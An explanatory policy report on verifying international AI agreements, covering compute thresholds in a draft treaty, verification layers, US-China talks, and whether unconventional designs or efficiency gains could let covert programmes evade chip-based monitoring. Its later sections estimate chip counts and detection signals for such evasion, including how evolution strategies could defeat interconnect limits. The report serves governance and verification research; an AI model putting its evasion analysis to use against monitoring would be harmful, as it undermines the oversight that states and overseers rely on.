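# Can AI verification detect programmes that avoid known designs?

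## What does verifying an AI agreement involve?

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps to agreed rules. The term comes from arms control. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the agency refers apparent violations to the United Nations Security Council. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has studied how verification could work for artificial intelligence, so that one government could check that another had not trained a forbidden model, skipped a required safety test or built a secret data centre.

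No international verification regime for AI is publicly known to be in force. There are proposals, some of them detailed, as well as security features in chips already on sale and early discussions between Washington and Beijing. Capability tracking is related to verification but looser. It means estimating how capable a programme's AI is or could become, from either its inputs (chips, computing, staff) or its outputs (test results, visible effects), and a government can do it without any agreement.

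Most of the proposals focus on computers, on the assumption that an advanced AI project will look roughly like today's: a large building, thousands of specialised chips and a familiar kind of training. A covert programme, meaning an AI project hidden from the verifiers, might follow that pattern and try to avoid detection. It might also adopt an unconventional design, meaning a model structure, learning method or kind of hardware that the monitoring methods were not designed for.

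### How developers produce a frontier model

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Its architecture determines how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. Most large language models use one called the transformer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on a huge body of data. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

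Both activities consist almost entirely of arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and the computing used to train a model is usually measured by the total number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The paper lists it among the near-frontier models of 2025.

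Developers do that much arithmetic on AI chips, which are processors specialised for neural networks, rather than on ordinary computers. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. At half that speed, a plausible average over a long job, one H100 would need more than 250 years to do as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1's training took, and 2,000 would need about 47 days. The chips must exchange data constantly while they work, so developers usually house them together, with enough power and cooling for thousands of processors.

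### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the verifier's task into parts. It is a working paper without formal peer review, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller activities. Monitoring those would require far more precise methods and intrusive inspections of small clusters and even consumer hardware.

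The process starts with a declaration. Companies or governments report which large collections of AI chips they own and what they ran on them, including the models, the data and the code. Since this is some of the most valuable information that an AI company has, Baker and colleagues want it to pass through technology that lets an inspector run agreed tests without taking a copy of anything. The verifier then has to establish four claims:

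1. **The declared models were produced as claimed.** A company might report a harmless training run while its chips were busy with something else.
2. **The declared models have the required properties.** A declaration can be honest and still reveal a violation, for example if the training data contain prohibited biological sequences and the company hopes that nobody will look.
3. **The declarations account for all use of known data centres.** Otherwise a forbidden job could run between the permitted ones.
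4. **No hidden data centres or chip collections exist.** This includes large numbers of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four claims are true, all large-scale computing has been declared and complies with the rules. The scheme also shows where a regime is weak. Someone who wants to cheat will target the claim that the verifier checks worst, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. Baker and colleagues note that several small violations under different claims could add up to a large one, which is a reason to set the threshold for each check below the limit that the agreement is meant to enforce.

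Testing the AI products that a country's companies offer to the public would be simpler, and might be enough for some rules. But this testing misses anything that a state keeps to itself, and a dishonest developer might recognise the test and have the model behave differently. Such tests also can't show how a model was made. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to document their systems' abilities, but warns that this self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

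Checks differ in how much they depend on prior knowledge of what AI development looks like, which matters when a design is unconventional. Inspectors searching for a hidden cluster need to know what sort of machine to look for. Those accounting for the use of a known cluster must be able to tell one workload, or computing job, from another. Inspectors can test a model's properties only if someone has handed over the model.

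### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could address all four claims on its own, so the others could still work if one failed.

| Layer | What a verifier observes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Records that AI chips keep of the work they run | Unsolved technical problems; a state may distrust the chips' suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
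| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Physical signals such as power use, which indicate how much computing took place; trusted machines re-run parts of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Depends on how many people are in on a violation, and how loyal they are |
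| Interviews | What staff answer under questioning, and where their accounts conflict | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | What agencies learn from human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Satellite images and open sources come in as supplements, since Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

The six layers are at very different stages of development. Arms control offers precedents for interviews and intelligence work, and a whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so states could begin with these fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work. The three technical layers have mostly not been built. The main exception is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that allows several parties to run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing one another's secrets. Nvidia,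 Huawei and Google have built versions or announced plans for them, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried some in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could hack the current versions. They think cheats could probably get round the technical layers until there has been much more research, investment and hostile testing.

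*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, sounds more confident. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, and others only after major spending on new infrastructure. Baker and colleagues also believe that verification is achievable, but they place more emphasis on how much of it nobody has built yet.

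### A draft treaty

What an inspector must see depends on what the parties have promised, so this report uses one specific proposal as its example throughout. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published the full text of a possible treaty. MIRI's researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every intellectual task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty would therefore have a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI in use.

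Its central instrument is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies (some domestic laws already contain one). The draft has two main ones:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", it bans training altogether. DeepSeek-R1 is four times over this line.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", they need neither.

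For models that predate the treaty the ban on further training starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP, since such training builds on work already done.

A second set of terms deals with hardware. The draft requires any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 H100-equivalents) to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit exempts small businesses and laboratories but covers anything resembling a commercial AI data centre. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory onward.

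The hardware limit protects the 10^24 FLOP threshold better than the 10^22 FLOP Monitored Threshold. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s, running at half its peak speed, would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which leaves a lot of time to notice it. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. For clusters within the limit, verifying compliance with the Monitored Threshold therefore requires other kinds of evidence.

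The third part restricts research. Scher and colleagues would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the verification methods, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Between the two thresholds, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, or allowlist. The coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

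They describe their numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The proposed treaty is still a useful example, partly because its definitions show where a rule depends on today's technology. Article I forbids the development of superintelligence "by any means", which covers every conceivable design. The definition of a training run is narrower. It includes any search or learning method, so an unfamiliar way of learning would count, but what is trained must be the parameters of a neural network. AI chips are defined as integrated circuits made with a manufacturing process of the 28-nanometre generation or finer, including chips repurposed from another use. A programme built on something other than neural networks, or on other kinds of device, would violate Article I without clearly falling under the numerical limits that inspectors are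 supposed to check.

### Why watch computing?

Inspectors could in principle track an ingredient of AI other than chips, and Baker and colleagues consider electricity and algorithms. Electricity has so many other uses that its consumption would reveal little about AI. Algorithms and data take up so little space that a thorough search for them would have to cover everything. AI chips are easier to track because they are specialised enough for their presence to be evidence of AI work, and bulky enough in the required numbers to be hard to hide.

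Four premises support the choice to monitor computing: advanced AI needs a great deal of it, it is physical, inspectors can count it, and few suppliers make the hardware. An unconventional design would weaken some of these premises more than others.

Above all, it would reduce the need for computing. Scher and colleagues cite historical estimates that the computation required to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods, a trend known as improving algorithmic efficiency. If the trend held, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would fall below the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold in a little over four years, without any exotic technology. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Scher and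 colleagues worry more about jumps than about the steady trend, because the trend can be anticipated.

They go further on ways of building AI other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which the whole field now relies. They write that such approaches would probably need far less computing, and concede that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They present this as an expectation and point to no existing system that supports it. Baker and colleagues observe that thousands of chips are still needed, despite advances, including DeepSeek-R1, that people expected to end that need.

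The premise that computing is physical holds up best. Any program must run on a machine that occupies space, draws power and gives off heat. An unconventional design can still change how much hardware is needed and what it looks like.

Measuring computation requires a common unit. The draft treaty counts operations either in the format used or as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever total is higher. But some experimental hardware does not use digital numbers. An analog device that computes with continuous voltages performs, strictly speaking, no floating-point operations (FLOP), so inspectors would need an agreed conversion to express its computing power in H100-equivalents.

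Because AI chips come from a small number of suppliers, a verifier can start counting them at the factory instead of searching for them around the world. This advantage disappears if a programme uses hardware from outside that supply chain. Even without unconventional designs, it could weaken if more countries learn to make ordinary AI chips.

Neither group of researchers believes that computing limits can hold for ever on their own. Baker and colleagues think preventing a given capability indefinitely is probably unrealistic, because chips and methods both improve. In their view, verification should monitor the most advanced systems so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments need longer than expected, states could also slow the improvement by limiting chip production and perhaps the more compute-intensive experiments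 with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly.

Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban instead. If inspectors found an unapproved method in a monitored training run, they would treat it as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. A new method would therefore draw attention to a programme if its training runs were monitored. The allowlist doesn't help inspectors find programmes that use undeclared hardware or runs too small to need approval, so discovering those depends on people and intelligence gathering.

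### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Any of this would need the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and their governments have begun to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a separate dialogue on AI. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

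Neither step involves limits on AI or inspection of anyone's computers. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up." Any of the technical layers would require opening it up somewhat, at least to machines that both sides trust.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Shortly before the meeting, VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters' sources as saying that the incident channel was still not operational. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides would use the meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Afterwards, he instead announced that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation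 should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This is a thin understanding about how AI is used. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls in general terms for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Such a promise would also be unusually hard to verify by counting chips, because the same data centre can serve a commander who makes decisions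 himself or one who leaves them to AI.

Washington's wider intentions are unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, citing Fox News, reports that Trump said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations. In Shenzhen he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the summit, his administration had tightened its rules on chip exports and on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was many years behind. If it succeeds, verifiers will have another supply chain to track.

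Twelve Chinese and Western experts outside government went into more detail in a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026 through the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that supports international dialogue on AI safety. In the paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They do not propose a treaty, and they write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

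## In what ways can an AI programme depart from known designs?

A programme might use a different architecture but train it in the usual way, or keep a familiar architecture but set the weights by a different learning method. It might also build AI without training a large neural network. Some of the world's largest models already use new architectures, but the alternatives to neural networks are mostly possibilities that treaty drafters mention in case they succeed.

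### Other architectures

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a transformer, attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computation. State-space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size memory, which they update with each token. Linear attention works in much the same way. A fixed-size memory can't hold everything, though, so developers usually combine either technique with some ordinary attention.

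These hybrids are now large and competitive. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that combines state-space and attention layers and has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, puts the training compute at about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold. In Nvidia's own tests, the model was about as accurate as other leading open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and generated text up to 5.9 times faster. Some of that speed advantage may come from software, because Nvidia did not run all the models on the same program.

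Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger still. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it by far the biggest open model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and its November successor, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. By the same rule of thumb, a model with that many active parameters passes the Strict Threshold after training on about 1.6 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Nvidia used. An agreement that defined advanced AI by operation count would cover these models, while one that defined it as "a large transformer" might miss them.

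Diffusion language models predict many tokens at once, whereas conventional models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time, from left to right, and never go back. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the most common version, in which developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and train the model to fill them in. To write, the model starts from a row of blanks, guesses them all at once, keeps some of the guesses and repeats until no blanks remain. This can be very fast, and Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from Inception, exceeds 1,000 tokens a second on standard chips.

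Diffusion is a way of training a network and generating text with it, and the network itself is usually still a transformer. Some developers retrain a conventional model instead of starting from scratch, as Google did to make its 26-billion-parameter diffusion model. The largest diffusion language model in the survey by Kuleshov and colleagues belongs to the LLaDA family, which Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figure for training computation in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. They used 10^22 FLOP to train a 10-billion-parameter model that starts from random tokens instead of blanks, and believed it was the largest publicly known model of that type. This equals the draft treaty's Monitored Threshold, and Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 660 times as much. Kuleshov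 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet trained a diffusion language model with the parameters, computing and data of a frontier model.

Training a diffusion language model from scratch also takes more computation than training an autoregressive one to predict text equally well. An influential earlier study had estimated that diffusion needed 16 times as much. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure the difference. When they scored each model in the order in which it actually generates tokens, diffusion models that work on the whole text at once needed 12.8 times as much computation as autoregressive ones. Newer designs that write block by block needed less as they came closer to writing one token at a time: 7.8 times as much with blocks of 32 tokens,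 and 3 times with blocks of four.

These measurements were made at 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the Strict Threshold, and the penalty could be different in a much larger run. But Kuleshov, who researches diffusion models, co-supervised the study, so any bias would probably favour diffusion. On this evidence, a secret programme that used diffusion would need more chips than a conventional programme of equal ability.

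Small recursive models and world models are less mature as general-purpose systems. A recursive model repeatedly passes its answer through the same small network to improve it. Because it reuses its weights, its parameter count understates how much computing it does, which is another reason to count operations. A world model learns to predict how a situation will develop. In JEPA, the version proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the model predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Both are usually neural networks with trained weights, so the draft treaty's definition of a training run would cover them.

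### Other learning methods

Developers train nearly all of these models by backpropagation. The computer compares the model's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error and which way to adjust it.

Evolution strategies skip the backward step. The computer makes many copies of the model, changes the weights of each copy slightly at random, and scores how well every copy does. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. *Beyond the Best Guess*, a 2026 paper on evolution strategies, gives the update as:

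θ(new) = θ(old) + α × (1/N) × Σ rₙεₙ

Here θ stands for the weights, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the random change to copy n, rₙ for that copy's score relative to the others, and α for the step size. The formula doesn't require knowing why a copy did well, so the method also works on systems that backpropagation can't handle, such as those whose weights are whole numbers.

Until recently, most researchers thought that evolution strategies would not work on large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first success in using them to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. This was fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, so most of the training had already been done with backpropagation.

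Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, went further and used evolution strategies to train a language model from scratch. The method is slow on AI chips partly because every copy of the model needs its own full set of random changes. Sarkar and colleagues built each set from two much thinner tables of numbers, which made training a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. They could then use up to 1,048,576 copies for each update. Their model, which computes only with 8-bit whole numbers, had a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte on new text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained by backpropagation.

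The result is striking, but the comparison is weak. Sarkar and colleagues trained the transformer with the simplest form of backpropagation-based learning, whereas developers of large models normally use more refined versions. Both scores are also poor, since large language models typically achieve less than one bit per byte on ordinary text. They found that training from scratch needs very large numbers of copies, and testing each one takes computing power. They have shown that the method can produce a language model, but not that it can produce a good one.

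Researchers have also tried local learning rules, under which each part of a network adjusts itself using only nearby signals, as neurons are thought to do. Whatever the learning rule, the result is still a network with weights, so inspectors can test it like any other if they obtain it.

### Other overall approaches

The notes to the draft treaty mention several routes that may not involve deep learning. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from how brains work, and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, could supply a wiring plan to copy. Genetic algorithms breed and select candidate solutions. "Good old-fashioned AI" uses handwritten rules and symbols. Program search, a related idea, has a computer look through possible programs for one that solves a problem. The result could be ordinary code without weights, but if a language model proposes the candidates, the search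 still depends on a conventional model.

Scher and colleagues would let the coalition restrict research into such approaches if these began to look likely to lead to superintelligence. They treat the approaches as possibilities and give no size, training cost or level of ability for any of them. Inspectors therefore have no reference system. They know roughly what a project like Nemotron 3 Ultra requires, but the amount of computing a brain-like AI would need is disputed.

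### Why would a programme choose an unusual design?

Developers usually depart from known designs for scientific or commercial reasons. Nvidia and Moonshot AI wanted models that handle long texts efficiently, and Inception wanted faster models. Such developers tend to advertise their new designs, and several of the models above are free to download.

Chip scarcity is another reason to depart from known designs. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so these companies have more to gain from designs that need less computation. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot AI claims that K3's new architecture, together with better data and training recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. But Nvidia, which makes the chips, also chose a hybrid, so an outsider can't tell from the design alone whether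 export controls influenced it.

A developer could also choose a design to evade monitoring. Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", along with ways of spreading training over many sites that could take it out of monitored facilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the treaty's lead author, lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions but cites no case of anyone choosing a design for this purpose. This is only slightly reassuring, because there is no international regime to evade yet and someone who had succeeded would have no reason to publish.

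### How serious is the threat of evasion by design?

The argument for taking it seriously has four premises:

1. There is a capable design that the monitoring methods were not built for.
2. A would-be evader can find it.
3. It can reach a dangerous level of capability.
4. It leaves a weaker signal than a conventional programme.

A single design has to meet all four conditions. A diffusion model, for example, is unconventional and works, but it fails the last one if it needs several times as much computing.

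Better designs may well exist. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more data-efficient methods are possible. But a method that needs less data would not necessarily need less computation, and it might also be another form of deep learning that runs on the same chips.

The early search for a new design could take little computing power. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could do that much computation in about three days. But the analysis covers only ideas that ended up in leading models, and all of them improved conventional designs. A search also uses computing power on ideas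 that fail, and nobody knows what it takes to find an entirely new approach.

Small experiments can also mislead. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in them scale poorly, and that the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. An evader would therefore eventually need a larger test, which is easier to detect. A ban would also leave fewer people looking for new designs. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But once AI systems can do most AI research, an evader will need computing power but few human experts.

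Reaching a dangerous level of ability is harder, because a design chosen for concealment must compete with designs chosen for performance. AI companies spend enormous sums looking for anything that gives them more ability for the same computing. If an unusual design did that, they would have good reason to adopt it, and inspectors would get to know it, as they could with linear attention. If its only advantage is that it is hard to detect, the evader sacrifices performance by using it. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that the most successful algorithms have been those that make the best use of the available hardware. Transformers replaced earlier networks because training them could keep modern chips fully occupied. Competition therefore favours designs that suit the chips verifiers count.

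This reply is convincing in today's market but would be less so under a treaty. An evader's model could be dangerous without being the best, and if the treaty stopped everyone else at 10^24 FLOP, conventional models would stop improving while the hidden programme continued to advance. Companies may also neglect a design that runs badly on AI chips, even if it could be made to work, because they test ideas on the hardware they own and care about the cost of serving millions of customers. And once governments had banned frontier research, much less of it would be published for inspectors to learn from.

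Whether a new design is harder to detect depends on which signal the verifier relies on. The large hybrids use as much computing as other big models, and diffusion probably needs more. Evolution strategies are a greater concern, because the chips need to share only one score per copy of the model, whereas backpropagation requires them to exchange long lists of corrections. The draft treaty would allow inspectors to limit the connections between chips so that the chips could run models but not train them. This works because training with the methods of 2025 needs far more bandwidth than running a model does. If evolution strategies became competitive, slow connections would no longer rule out training, though inspectors could still count the chips and detect the power they draw.

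No published departure described here satisfies all four premises. But the premises are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance that all four hold. A method that needed a thousandth of today's computation would, because it needed so little, be easier to find in small experiments, easier to develop to a dangerous level and harder to detect. A large fall in the computation required is therefore more worrying than an unfamiliar design alone.

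### Who might try?

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and the realistic departures differ for each.

A secret state project, such as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, would be very good at security, and verifiers might not know that it existed. A state can accept inefficiency, so it could use diffusion despite the extra computing, or an evolution strategy despite the million copies it needs. It could also pay for years of research into brain-like AI. Yet a state that already has a hidden data centre has little need for an exotic design, because a conventional one is proven and its engineers know how to build it. A familiar architecture with some secret improvements seems more likely. Scher describes how a project might test new methods on small secret clusters, then want to use large monitored ones for the main training run, where a review of its code could expose it.

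Established developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, are known to the verifiers and generally obey the law. For them, the realistic departure is a new architecture, since such companies already produce them and have the chips to test them at scale. Inspectors would have difficulty deciding what counts as forbidden research. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI changed the 24 layers that did not use linear attention so that each token attends to no more than 2,048 earlier positions. Under the draft treaty, that might be routine engineering or a prohibited gain in efficiency, depending on how the coalition defined forbidden research. Scher also suggests testing developers' models for improvements that their declared work can't explain, which would at least show where to investigate.

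Rogue academics and other researchers with little money may act out of ideology. Scher expects them to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. They could not train a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra from scratch, because it would take about 26 years on 16 H100s running at half their peak speed. The draft treaty allows no more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. They could fine-tune smaller open models or work on recursive models and program search, where useful experiments may fit on a few machines. Some might reveal their work by publishing results. The others would be very hard to find by looking for hardware, since Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of around eight H100s in the world.

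## How much computing would an unconventional programme need?

Sixteen H100s can't train a frontier model in any useful time with today's methods. With a sufficiently efficient method they could, so what verifiers have to look for depends on how much efficiency a programme can gain. For a single training run, the number of chips is:

N = C / (E × r × u × T)

Here C is the computation that a conventional method would take, in FLOP, and E is the efficiency gain, so a new method with E = 10 needs a tenth as many operations. Each chip has a peak speed r and runs for a time T at an average fraction u of that speed.

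Suppose that C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold and about 75 times the estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, twice the H100's maximum, to allow for servers, network and cooling.

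| Efficiency gain (E) | Training computation (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10 | 5 × 10^25 | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| 100 | 5 × 10^24 | 1,450 | 2 MW |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 145 | 0.2 MW |

The top row describes a very large data centre. The bottom row describes fewer than 20 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in a room.

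A covert programme could acquire even 145,000 chips illegally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. But that total covers the whole country, and a covert programme would have to gather its share unnoticed.

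At a gain of E = 500, the example run drops to the Strict Threshold, but it would still need about 290 H100s to finish in 100 days, well over the draft treaty's limit of 16. To finish in the same time on 16 H100s, a programme would need a gain of about 9,000. If it could wait four years, it would need a gain of about 620.

The formula covers only one successful training run, so a programme would need more computing for experiments, failed attempts and running the finished model. A lower u can also offset a higher E. A design that needs a tenth of the operations but keeps the chips a tenth as busy needs as many chips as before. Some unconventional designs have an E below 1. If the 12.8-fold penalty that Wang and colleagues measured for diffusion language models held at this scale, the example run would take about 1.9 million H100s.

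### How fast does efficiency improve?

The threefold yearly fall in computation that Scher and colleagues cite is at the low end. Recent central estimates run up to about 60.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The team started from a standard formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then let both inputs count for more each year, so that a model with N parameters in year Y performs like one with N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters in the base year Y₀. The fitted growth rates imply that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a similar guess from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,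 who put the figure at about 4 in 2025.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of prediction error. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale of ability covering 179 models. They assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

ability = k × log(computation) + b

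The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the method. Comparisons of different-sized models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family gave an average k of 0.168, assuming that each generation shared one training recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20, while the overall range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

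The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The median slope implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives a factor of 60. MIRI forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

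These estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. MIRI's also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. It also measures catch-up, which is how little computing a developer needs to reach a level someone else has already reached.

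The statistics are also fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, acknowledges that the estimate wrongly treated all developers as equally good at any given time. A critic has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. MIRI's method avoids the assumption of equally good developers but fits each line to only a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and took about a fifth of the training computation. Extended over a year, that single comparison would imply a gain of about 244 million times (5^12). Developers may also tune their models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

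The Epoch AI author's personal best guess is 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The table shows how long the gains in the chip calculation would take at each central estimate, if the rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years to E = 10 | Years to E = 100 | Years to E = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
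| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI's author | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Catch-up is the relevant measure for a verifier worried about a fixed level of capability, but some catch-up depends on larger models that already exist. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training computation, a gain of more than 30 times. A covert programme could use distillation to copy models that an agreement had left in circulation, but it would need other methods to surpass them.

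### Do the gains depend on scale?

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. Epoch AI's author points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, although the two have fairly similar designs. Better training data probably explains much of the difference. Another possible explanation is that a few innovations became more valuable as training runs grew.

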